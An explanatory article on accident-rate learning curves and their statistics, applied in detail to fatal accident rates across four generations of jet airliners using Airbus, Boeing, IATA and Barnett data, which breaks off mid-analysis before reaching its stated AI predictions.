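# Accident-rate learning curves across technology generations and what they predict for AI

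## What is an accident-rate learning curve?

An accident-rate learning curve shows how a technology's accident rate changes as people gain experience with it. The idea comes from manufacturing. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) reported that in aircraft assembly the eighth plane typically took 80% as much direct labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Safety researchers draw the same kind of curve for failures, but measure experience in flights, miles or hours of operation instead of planes built.

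Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since the first jet airliners, and several other hazardous industries have also become safer as they grew. These records are one of the few available guides to how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) systems might become reliable. How useful they are depends on what the accident rates measure and why they fell.

### Accidents and exposure

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they happened. If airlines have 10 accidents in 1 million flights one year and 20 in 4 million flights ten years later, the number of accidents has doubled, but the risk per flight has halved, from 10 accidents per million flights to 5. When use grows quickly, the number of accidents can rise even while a technology becomes much safer.

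The United Nations agency for civil aviation, ICAO, measures exposure in departures. It counted 85 accidents on 38 million airline flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, compared with 95 accidents and 2.6 per million in 2024. The choice of event also determines whether 2025 looks much better or much worse than 2024. Fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. An index of the potential for loss of life, published by the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), nearly tripled from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

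The definitions used in accident statistics also change. Many long aviation series count hull losses, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair. IATA replaced its hull-loss rates with accident rates in its report on 2025, after finding that owners had left some aircraft unrepaired for economic reasons rather than because of severe damage. Damage that owners would repair on a new airliner can make an old one of little value a hull loss, so hull-loss rates tend to make newer designs look safer by comparison.

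Small counts are also noisy. If the underlying risk and the traffic were the same in both years, 14 fatal accidents would still split by chance 10 to 4 or more unevenly about one time in six. One good year is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and analysts of rare accidents usually pool many years.

### Year, exposure or generation

The simplest plot puts calendar years on the horizontal axis. It needs no theory, but it combines the effects of everything that changed over those years, including aircraft, airports, weather forecasting and pilot training.

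A learning curve in the strict sense plots the accident rate against accumulated exposure, meaning all the flights or miles since the technology entered service. This suits the view that lessons come from use, because a year of heavy use moves the technology further along the curve than a year of light use.

The remaining option is to group designs by technology generation, such as all fly-by-wire airliners, and give each generation its own rate or curve. This shows whether a new design starts out safer than the old one did, which a single pooled line cannot show. In aircraft factories, according to *Profit from the Learning Curve*, a design change in the middle of a production run made labour hours jump and then drop quickly back towards the old line, a break the industry called a "scallop". An entirely new model essentially restarted the curve, at about the labour that the first plane of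 the previous type had needed. If accidents followed the same pattern, each new generation would start out about as dangerous as the previous one had been at its start, whereas it would start out safer if lessons carried over between designs.

### The power law

The most common formula for a declining failure rate is the power law:

rate = K × N^(−a)

N is accumulated exposure. K is the accident rate when N equals one unit, such as one million flights. A larger exponent a means the rate falls faster as exposure accumulates. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −a.

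If K = 10 accidents per million flights and a = 0.4, the rate is 10 × 10^(−0.4), or about 4.0 per million, after 10 million flights and about 1.6 per million after 100 million. Each tenfold increase in cumulative flights cuts the rate by about 60%, so each further 60% reduction takes ten times as many additional flights as the one before. Halving the rate requires about 5.7 times as many cumulative flights.

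Reliability engineers call this the Duane model, and a later statistical version the Crow-AMSAA model. J. T. Duane noticed in 1964 that test data from many kinds of equipment fell close to such a line, according to *Duane plots*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. As a rule of thumb, the handbook puts the exponent a between 0.3, for a minimally effective test programme, and 0.6, near the best that engineers achieve. Halving the rate takes ten times the exposure at 0.3 and about three times at 0.6. Wright's 80% curve for labour has an exponent of 0.32.

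Duane's plots use the cumulative average, all failures so far divided by all exposure so far, which lags behind the current rate. In the handbook's example, a machine failed 8 times in 1,500 hours, an average of 187 hours between failures. Most of the failures came early, and the fitted exponent of 0.437 implies about 333 hours between failures by the end of the test.

The lag can also create the appearance of progress. A system might fail 10 times in its first 100 hours and then once every 100 hours. Its cumulative rate per 100 hours would fall from 10 to 5.5 after 200 hours and to 1.9 after 1,000, although the system has not improved since hour 100. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper by Jones from NASA's Ames Research Center, shows that a cumulative rate can fall in inverse proportion to time in this way simply because an early burst of failures is averaged over more hours.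 Lifetime accident rates for an aircraft type have the same problem.

Exposure alone does not make a system safer. The main assumption of the model in NIST's *NHPP power law* is that engineers keep introducing improvements while the test runs. Once they stop, the failure rate stays at the last level reached, however long the system keeps running.

The exponent is also hard to estimate from few failures. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* fits 10 failures in 1,500 hours and estimates 310 hours between failures at the end, with an 80% confidence interval of 158 to 549. Long extrapolations magnify this uncertainty. In a hypothetical calculation for self-driving cars, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) kept the starting failure rate and the safety target fixed and varied only the exponent. The cars needed about 4 × 10^12 test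 miles with an exponent of 0.5 and about 10^21 with an exponent of 0.3.

### Exponential decline towards a floor

A power law falls for ever. The other standard form levels off:

rate = F + (S − F) × e^(−cN)

S is the starting rate, F is the floor that the rate approaches, e is the constant (about 2.718), and c sets how quickly the gap between the rate and the floor closes. With S = 10 accidents per million flights, F = 1 and c = 0.1 per million flights, the rate after 10 million flights is 1 + 9 × e^(−1), or about 4.3. The gap between the rate and the floor halves every 6.9 million flights. The safety analysts Romney Duffey and John Saull have argued that one curve of this type fits all industries.

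The two worked examples compare as follows, in accidents per million flights:

| Accumulated flights | Power law (a = 0.4) | Exponential (floor of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 million | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 million | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Nobody could tell the curves apart using real, noisy data from the first 10 million flights, but they give different predictions about whether the accident rate will ever drop below 1.

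Test records give some support to a floor. Jones examined 14 sets of failure times, most from US military handbooks. In 10 of them the cumulative failure rate fell, ending on average at 17% of its initial value, and in the other 4 it rose. The count of 10 out of 14 is weak evidence by itself. In the best-known set, the initial rate rests on a single early failure, and a rate computed from one failure exceeds the long-run rate 63% of the time even in a system that never changes. The size of the falls is better evidence, since several were more than tenfold.

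Allowing for a floor, a constant background failure rate, can drastically change the fitted exponent. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (Jones, 2022) reports a plain power-law fit to that same set of 56 failures, with an exponent of 0.28. The other NASA paper subtracts a constant background rate and finds an exponent of 0.96 over the first ten failures. On that reading, the early faults disappeared quickly and the failure rate was steady for the rest of the test, whereas the plain fit implies slow improvement without end. Jones proposes a compromise, a power law plus a constant, which stops falling when the engineers stop making repairs.

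### From exposure to calendar time

Forecasts usually concern years, so the exposure scale needs converting. Suppose that accumulated exposure grows at a continuous rate g, where g = 0.05 means about 5% a year. After t years it has multiplied by e^(gt). Under a power law the failure rate has then multiplied by e^(−agt), which is an exponential decline in time, and its halving time is

0.693 / (a × g) years,

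where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a = 0.4 and 5% growth, the rate halves every 35 years. If accumulated use instead doubles every year, g is 0.693 and the halving time drops to two and a half years. The exponent is identical in both cases, so a young technology that is spreading fast can improve quickly on the calendar without learning any more from each use.

The same arithmetic implies that the accident rate falls more slowly once annual use stops growing, because accumulated exposure then rises by a constant amount each year and g shrinks. At a = 0.4, a technology with ten years of constant use would need about 47 more to halve its rate.

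The conversion also makes it hard to tell from historical data whether experience or the passage of time caused the improvement. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two explanations using costs for 51 products and technologies. The two models forecast costs about equally well, because accumulated production had mostly grown along a smooth exponential, which makes them mathematically equivalent. Only large swings in production growth would distinguish them. Lafond and colleagues also cite work in which costs kept falling exponentially where experience had not grown exponentially, and they point out that lower prices can also raise production, which reverses the causation. Accident data have the same problem, because people fly more when flying is safer.

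### Why the curves have these shapes

In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) derives both forms from one model of learning. A learner, which may be a person, an organisation or a neural network, meets situations of various kinds, one after another. Its level of learning is the probability that it has already mastered the next situation and has not forgotten it. In the simplest version, the learner masters a situation after one encounter.

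If M kinds of situation are equally frequent, the share still unmastered after D encounters declines exponentially, as about e^(−D/M). With 1,000 kinds, 37% remain unmastered after 1,000 encounters and under 1% after 5,000.

Real environments tend to have a few common situations and a long tail of rare ones. If the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−(1+b)), where a smaller b means a heavier tail, then the unmastered share follows a power law with exponent b/(1+b). The exponent is 1/2 for b = 1 and 1/3 for b = 0.5, both within the range that NIST gives for equipment tests. The learner masters the common situations early, and each remaining one takes longer to appear. Jones describes the same pattern in hardware, where frequent faults appear and get fixed first, and rare ones dominate later testing.

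The curve has a floor because the learner forgets. If the learner masters an unmastered situation with probability w each time it meets one, and loses a mastered one with probability u each time it recurs, the unmastered share of situations settles at u/(w + u). With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, that share never falls below 10%. Novikov also proves that the curve never rises if there is no forgetting and the mix of situations stays the same. In the model, a rising failure rate therefore means that the learner has forgotten something or that the mix has changed.

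The model treats each situation as either mastered or not, and mastering one doesn't help with similar ones. It therefore leaves out generalisation, which is central to how neural networks learn. Predicting accidents also requires an assumption about how often an unmastered situation leads to one. Novikov also shows that other mechanisms produce power laws of the same shape, such as averaging over many learners who each improve exponentially at different speeds. An industry of fast-learning and slow-learning airlines could follow a power law even if no single airline does. A good fit is therefore not evidence of what caused the decline.

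### When there have been no accidents

If a new system has no recorded failures, no curve can be fitted, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit on its failure rate. After n failure-free trials, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and says reviewers should also ask how thoroughly researchers looked for the harm.

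The bound falls slowly as accident-free trials accumulate. One million flights without a fatal accident would show only that the rate is probably below 3 per million, while the worldwide rate in 2025 was 0.11 per million. Showing that it is probably below 0.11 would take about 27 million such flights, more than two-thirds of a year's airline traffic. The true rate may also be far lower than the bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that treating the bound as an estimate can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and all test the same system under the conditions of real use. If engineers change the system halfway through, the earlier trials count only to the extent that the new version shares the old one's faults.

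## How far have fatal accident rates fallen across four generations of jet airliners?

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (February 2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell from 2.45 per million flights for the first generation of jet airliners to 0.04 for the fourth, a factor of about 60. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) groups accidents by decade instead and reports a 60% fall between the last two decades. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures passenger deaths rather than accidents and finds that the risk has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s.

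### Airbus's four generations

Airbus sorts airliners by the technology in the cockpit and flight controls.

| Generation | In service from | Defining technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, DC-9, A300, early 737s and 747s |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | Boeing 757 and 767, MD-80, later 737s |
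| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | A320, A330, Boeing 777 and 787 |

A flight management system is a computer that works out the route and guides the aircraft along it. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection is software in those computers that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. Because aircraft are grouped into generations by technology, a recent aircraft such as the Boeing 737 MAX counts as generation 3.

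The latest rates for each generation are ten-year averages per million flights:

| Generation | Ten years ending in about | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Airbus plots a generation only for years in which its aircraft made more than a million flights, so the first generation's line stops around 1981 and the second's around 2008. The first generation's rate of 2.45 therefore describes flying in the 1970s, with the airports, air traffic control and pilot training of that time. It doesn't measure how safely an airline could operate a Boeing 707 today.

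Only generations 3 and 4 have rates for the same year. In 2025, generation 3's fatal accident rate was 3.5 times that of generation 4, and its hull-loss rate was 4.4 times as high. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground, the fatal accident rates were 0.13 for generation 3 and 0.02 for generation 4.

Each line also starts in the tenth year after the generation entered service, so the generation's first decade, when a learning curve should be steepest, appears as a single point.

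### What the two manufacturers count

Airbus's statistics cover jets with more than 40 passenger seats, including freighters, on flights that carry passengers, cargo or mail for payment. Boeing's cover jets heavier than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) and include training and positioning flights. Boeing leaves out aircraft built in China and the former Soviet Union because it lacks data on their operations. For 2025, Airbus counted 35.2 million flights and Boeing 33.1 million.

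Airbus and Boeing both counted three fatal accidents and six hull losses in 2025, but their lists of hull losses differed. Airbus included an Embraer ERJ-145, a small regional jet that Boeing does not cover. Boeing included a 46-year-old 727 whose landing gear had failed, which is missing from Airbus's account of the year.

Boeing calls an accident fatal if someone dies of their injuries within 30 days. Airbus's written definition also covers serious injuries, but in practice Airbus seems to count only accidents that cause deaths. For example, it lists a cabin fire at Busan in January 2025 as non-fatal, even though Boeing records serious injuries from the same fire.

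Neither company counts sabotage, terrorism or military action. Airbus also excludes suicide, and Boeing excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or others. Both leave out any accident of unknown cause until the official investigation classifies it, so the rates for the most recent years may later rise. For example, Boeing has only now added the 2016 crash of EgyptAir Flight 804, after an international study group changed its category from "unknown" to fire.

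### Boeing's decades and aircraft types

Boeing reports that from 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 the fatal accident rate fell by 60%, the hull-loss rate by 58% and the rate of all accidents by 35%, while departures grew by 22%. There were 31 fatal accidents in the later decade. Dividing Boeing's regional accident counts by its regional rates gives about 285 million departures for that decade, so the fatal accident rate was about 0.11 per million departures.

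The total accident rate fell more slowly than the fatal rate because most accidents kill nobody. Of the 36 accidents on Boeing's list for 2025, 33 were non-fatal, and many were tail strikes on landing or collisions on the ground with vehicles or other aircraft. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the total rate hardly changed between the two decades (1.10 and 1.11 per million), while the fatal rate fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

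Boeing also gives lifetime hull-loss rates for each type of aircraft. These are some of them, per million departures:

| Type | Airbus generation | Hull losses | Hull-loss rate | Rate of hull losses with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired types, such as the 707 and Comet | Mostly 1 | 392 | 5.65 | 3.04 |
| 727 | 2 | 96 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 737-100 and -200 | 2 | 103 | 1.76 | 0.87 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 68 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
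| MD-11 | 3 | 11 | 3.41 | 1.86 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A320 family, original engines | 4 | 32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The rate of fatal hull losses fell by a factor of about ten across three series of 737. Rates can differ even more within a generation. Airbus puts both the MD-11 and the 737-600 to -900 in generation 3, but the MD-11, which now flies mainly as a freighter, has a rate more than 20 times that of those 737s. Their rate almost matches that of the A320 family, which belongs to generation 4. A generation's average therefore depends heavily on which of its types airlines were flying at the time.

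### The risk to a passenger

Barnett divides the number of passengers killed by the number who boarded. A crash that kills everyone on a full airliner therefore adds far more to this figure than a runway accident with one death, whereas Airbus and Boeing count each as one fatal accident. Barnett prefers this measure because "it literally reflects the fraction of passengers who perished during air journeys" (MIT News, *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, 2020). The passenger totals come mostly from World Bank data, and the deaths include those from deliberate attacks.

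MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives the latest figures, from a paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Barnett's slides, published by the US aviation research consortium NEXTOR (2019), have the same values for the first five periods. The halving times in the last column are calculated using the midpoints of neighbouring periods.

| Period | One death per | Halving time since the previous period |
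|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 9.1 years |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 12.6 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 9.5 years |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 6.5 years |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 9.4 years |

The periods are long because, as Barnett noted in *Aviation Safety* (2020), air travel killed 12 people in 2017 and 473 in 2018.

The world average also combines very different levels of risk. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022, the risk was about one death per 80 million boardings in each of the two safer groups, while the third group's risk was 36.5 times that of the safest. The low figures depend on very few events. A single China Eastern crash in 2022 killed 123 of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups.

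### How long does it take for the rate to halve?

If a rate falls from R₀ to R₁ over t years at a constant percentage per year, its halving time is

t × 0.693 / ln(R₀/R₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Airbus's fatal accident rate went from 2.45 in 1981 to 0.04 in 2025. The ratio is 61, its logarithm is 4.1, and the halving time over those 44 years is about 7.4 years. Boeing's rate fell to 40% of its earlier level between decades whose midpoints are ten years apart, which gives 10 × 0.693 / ln(2.5), or about 7.6 years.

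Other measures give longer times. IATA's fatal accident rate, which also covers turboprops, fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025*.

| Series | Measure | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, generation 1 to 4 | Fatal accidents per flight | 1981 to 2025 | 7.4 years |
| Airbus, generation 1 to 4 | Hull losses per flight | 1981 to 2025 | 8.0 years |
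| Boeing | Fatal accidents per flight | 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | 7.6 years |
| Boeing | Hull losses per flight | 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | 8.0 years |
| Boeing | All accidents per flight | 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | 16 years |
| Barnett | Deaths per boarding | 1968–1977 to 2018–2022 | 9.0 years |
| IATA | Fatal accidents per flight | 2012–2016 to 2021–2025 | 13 years |

The close match between 7.4 and 7.6 years is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two points give a halving time, whatever happened between them, and there is no third point to check it against. Airbus's intermediate values do not fall at a steady rate. The halving time is about 24 years from generation 1 in 1981 to generation 2 in 2008, but under 6 years from generation 2 to generation 3 in 2025. The remaining drop, from generation 3 to generation 4, is a difference between two fleets in the same year.

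The halving time also depends on where the series starts and stops. Boeing describes the improvement in the first decade of jet travel as dramatic, so a series that began in 1959 would give a shorter halving time than one that began in 1981. Airbus puts the single-year fatal accident rate for all generations combined at 0.39 in 2005, 0.12 in 2024 and 0.09 in 2025. The halving time from 2005 is 11.2 years if the series ends in 2024 and 9.5 years if it ends in 2025.

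Barnett's series is better evidence of a long trend because it has six points. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six gives a halving time of 9.0 years, the same as the first and last points alone give. But the halving time between neighbouring periods varied from 6.5 to 12.6 years.

### How few accidents lie behind the rates

By Boeing's count, fatal accidents fell from roughly 63 in one decade to 31 in the next. If accidents occur independently and at random, these counts are consistent with a true fall in the accident rate of between 38% and 74%, or a halving time of between 14 and 5 years. IATA's slower decline is at least as uncertain. At about 33 million flights a year, its rates imply about 47 fatal accidents in the first five years and 29 in the last five, and chance alone could make a true halving time of seven years look like 13.

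Generation 4 has had even fewer fatal accidents. These aircraft made about 59% of all flights in 2025, up from about 48% in 2015. Allowing for the drop in traffic during the pandemic, they made roughly 165 million flights between 2016 and 2025. A rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights corresponds to six or seven in those ten years, of which three or four killed someone other than people on the ground. Seven accidents are consistent with a true rate between about 0.02 and 0.09 per million flights.

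Generation 3 had about 19 fatal accidents on some 140 million flights over the same decade. Because this count and generation 4's count of 7 are both small, generation 3's true fatal accident rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 8 times generation 4's. The data support the conclusion that generation 4 had a lower rate, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The precision of an accident rate depends mainly on the number of accidents, so the 293 million flights that generation 4 has made since 1988 do not by themselves make its rate precise, although Airbus describes them as a strong statistical basis. The ten-year averages can also look misleadingly smooth, because each value shares nine of its ten years with the one before.

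### The missing crash of Air India Flight 171

On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Airbus and Boeing left the crash out of their 2026 editions because investigators had not yet established its cause, so Boeing's table shows no hull losses for the 787.

An interim report on the Air India crash found that the cockpit fuel switches had moved to "cutoff", which shut down the engines (The Week, *One year of Air India tragedy*, 2026). It did not settle why they moved. On 18 November 2026, the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). The court was hearing a petition from the captain's father for a separate, independent inquiry. A day later,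 the court gave the government two more weeks (IANS, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion*, 2026). No final report had appeared by early December.

One more accident on about 165 million flights would add 0.006 per million to generation 4's rate. Since 0.04 is itself a rounded figure, the new value would be about 0.046, with a range of 0.041 to 0.051. The effects on the other results would be modest:

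| Result | Without Air India 171 | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 4 fatal accidents per million flights | 0.04 | about 0.046 |
| The same, without accidents that killed only people on the ground | 0.02 | about 0.026 |
| Generation 4 hull losses per million flights | 0.10 | about 0.106 |
| Generation 3 fatal rate divided by generation 4 fatal rate | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Halving time from Airbus's end points | 7.4 years | 7.7 years |
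| Halving time from Boeing's decades | 7.6 years | 7.8 years |

Boeing records 1,115 deaths on board in 2016–2025. The crash would raise that total by 22% but the number of fatal accidents by only 3%.

If investigators find that a mechanical fault or an unintended action caused the crash, the two companies' rules require them to add it to later editions. If investigators conclude that someone cut off the fuel deliberately, both companies will leave it out permanently, and the published rate for generation 4 will not include the deadliest airline crash of 2025. Barnett's measure covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so it should include the passengers' deaths in either case.

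## How much of that fall came from better aircraft?

Airbus attributes the gaps between generations mainly to cockpit technology. Its evidence is good for losses of control and flights into terrain, although airlines also fitted terrain warning systems to older aircraft. But the fatal accident rate also fell within each recent generation. By a rough calculation, replacing third-generation aircraft with fourth-generation ones accounts for only 10–13% of the fall between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025.

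### Airbus's case by type of accident

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* pairs three types of accident with the technology meant to prevent them.

| Type of accident | Generations compared | Fall in fatal accident rate | Technology credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | 2 to 3 | 87% | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warning |
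| Loss of control in flight | 3 to 4 | 91% | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection |
| Runway excursion | 3 to 4 | 60% | Energy management systems |

Between 2005 and 2025, 68% of fatal accidents were of three types. In a controlled flight into terrain, the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising the danger. In a loss of control, the crew lose command of the aircraft in the air, for example by stalling it, and the main cause is not a technical failure. In a runway excursion, the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway.

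The percentages in the table compare averages over each generation's whole life, so they also compare different periods. More than half of generation 4's flights took place in the last ten years, compared with only about 30% of generation 3's. Anything that made all flying safer in those years therefore lowered generation 4's average accident rate more than generation 3's.

The difference in fatal loss-of-control accidents remains under a stricter test that compares both generations over the same years. In 2016–2025, generation 3 aircraft had 0.06 of these accidents per million flights and generation 4 aircraft had none. At generation 3's rate, generation 4's roughly 165 million flights would have produced about ten, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 20,000. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but differences between the airlines that fly the two generations might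 be.

The lower rate of runway excursions is much harder to credit to technology. In 2007, Airbus began fitting a system that warns pilots when they are unlikely to stop before the end of the runway. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017), about 5% of the world fleet had such technology in 2016. Yet generation 4 already had 0.07 hull losses from runway excursions per million flights, 63% below generation 3's rate of 0.19. Equipment on so few aircraft cannot have produced most of that gap. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015* had called the effect of the new technology "not measurable… yet". By 2025, still only 18% of the fleet had it.

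### How terrain warning and envelope protection work

The earliest ground proximity warning systems used a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it. If the ground approached too quickly, an alarm warned the crew to climb. The system had little ability to detect terrain ahead, so it gave little warning of a steep mountainside, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains. In the 1990s the avionics company Honeywell developed an enhanced version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles covering nearly the whole world. It can warn of a mountain well before the aircraft reaches it, and a cockpit display shows the terrain ahead.

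Flight envelope protection addresses a different danger. In a conventional airliner, a pilot can keep pulling the nose up until the wings stall and lose much of their lift. An Airbus A320's computers check the pilot's commands against limits on speed, bank and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers raise the nose only as far as the highest safe angle of attack. Boeing's 777 and 787 make the controls harder to move near the limits but let the pilot exceed them.

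The protection depends on good sensor data. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers switched to a mode without full stall protection, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Airlines can add terrain warning to existing aircraft, but envelope protection is part of the control system and comes only with a new design. This difference makes it possible to separate the effect of new equipment from that of a new generation of aircraft.

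### Terrain warning on older aircraft

Older aircraft had terrain warning too. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, required the original system on large US airliners from 1974, according to its rule *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). Generation 3 entered service six years later, so US airlines had to install the system on generation 1 and 2 aircraft.

A generation 3 cockpit did not prevent terrain accidents by itself either. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757, a generation 3 aircraft, hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, killing 159 people. It carried the original terrain warning system, which sounded too late. The FAA then commissioned two studies of terrain accidents from 1985 to 1995, which found that the enhanced version of the system could have prevented 95–100% of them.

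The resulting rule covered old aircraft as well as new ones, including freighters. *SE001* (Potter, 2006) gives the final deadlines as March 2005 for the United States and January 2007 under ICAO's international standard. By May 2006, no US-registered aircraft with the enhanced system had flown into terrain. *Don Bateman*, Flight Safety Australia's obituary of the engineer who developed the systems, reports that such crashes by scheduled airlines worldwide fell from 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s to 0.15 by 2015, and that many of the remaining ones happened where the systems were not mandatory.

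Much of the 87% fall credited to generation 3 therefore came from equipment introduced well after that generation. This still counts as an improvement in the aircraft, because the equipment was on board, but it did not require a new basic design.

The two generations' recent records fit this account. Both carry equipment to prevent flights into terrain, and in 2016–2025 fatal accidents of this kind were almost absent from both, at 0.01 per million for generation 3 and zero for generation 4. Fatal losses of control still occurred in generation 3, which lacks generation 4's protection against them.

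### Who flies the older aircraft?

Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025, so comparing generations also largely means comparing Airbus with its competitors. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 but counts as generation 3, so the figures do not show whether newer aircraft in general are safer. If the MAX and its two fatal crashes were counted in generation 4, generation 3's fatal accident rate would be about 2.6 times generation 4's, rather than 3.5 times.

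Freighters also tend to be old. The six cargo aircraft on Boeing's accident list for 2025 were between 26 and 46 years old, and none belonged to generation 4. Cargo flights are a small minority of all flights, but they accounted for 6 of the 31 fatal accidents and 25 of the 81 hull losses in 2016–2025. If all six fatal cargo accidents involved generation 3 aircraft, leaving them out would reduce the ratio from 3.5 to about 2.4.

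A generation's accident rate can have little to do with its cockpit technology. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft, but envelope protection addresses none of their causes. A military helicopter collided with a regional jet, a 747 freighter left the runway and struck a ground vehicle, and an engine separated from the wing of an MD-11 freighter.

Regional differences are larger still. In 2016–2025, Boeing records 0.19 hull losses per million departures for airlines based in North America, Central America and the Caribbean, and 11.63 for those in Western and Central Africa. But the African figure represents only six losses in about half a million departures, too few to affect the world average much. Even if generation 3 aircraft accounted for every flight and all 22 hull losses of South American and sub-Saharan African airlines, excluding those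 flights would lower generation 3's rate only from 0.44 to about 0.32, still three times generation 4's. Regional differences on this scale cannot explain the whole gap between the generations, though airlines within a region also differ.

Comparing aircraft that do the same job removes some of these differences. *Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences* (Wild, 2024) examined incidents and accidents from 2008 to 2019 for the two best-selling families of short-haul jets. The 737s had 32% more runway excursions than expected, and the Airbuses had 36% fewer. Wild suggests that the airports they serve might explain this, but did not test it. The mix of accident types did not differ significantly between the families.

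Wild also found that between 2006 and 2020 the fatal hull-loss rate fell by 4.6% a year for the Airbus family and 1.6% for the 737. But these are Boeing's lifetime averages for each family, which lag behind current rates. The Airbus fleet was growing faster, so its average could fall faster even if the two families were equally safe in each year.

The closest match is between the original A320 family, which has envelope protection, and the 737-600 to -900, which does not. Their lifetime rates of fatal hull loss are almost equal, at 0.07 and 0.08 per million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the A320 because its average includes nine earlier years, when flying was more dangerous. Even so, it suggests that envelope protection accounts for much less than the full 3.5-fold gap between the generations.

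### Falls within each generation

Successive editions of Airbus's report show that new basic designs were not the only cause of improvement. If they had been, each generation's rate would have stayed flat, and the world average would have fallen only as airlines replaced their fleets. The table combines figures from Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2017* and *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958 / 2019* with those from the other editions. All are ten-year averages of fatal accidents per million flights.

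| Ten years ending in | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2016 | 1.86 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 2017 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2019 | – | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2025 | – | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The accident rate fell by 30% for generation 3 and 60% for generation 4 between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025. The accident counts are small, so neither fall is certain by itself. A longer comparison gives firmer evidence for generation 3, whose lifetime rate up to 2019 was 0.3, twice its rate from 2010 to 2019. That lifetime figure includes those ten years, so the rate before 2010 must have been higher, at roughly 0.4.

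Generation 2's accident rate rose instead. Its lowest sustained rate was about 0.7, according to Airbus, but its ten-year average had reached 2.13 by 2017. By then only about 400 of these aircraft remained in service, making 0.2 million flights a year, so a few accidents could change the rate a lot. The basic design had not changed, so the increase probably came from the age of the aircraft, the airlines still flying them and chance.

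A rough calculation can divide the recent fall into its parts. It averages Airbus's figures for each generation's share of flights in 2005, 2015 and 2025 to represent each decade, then combines those averages with the rates above. Generation 2's rate is the most uncertain input, so the calculation uses a range of values, each held constant over time.

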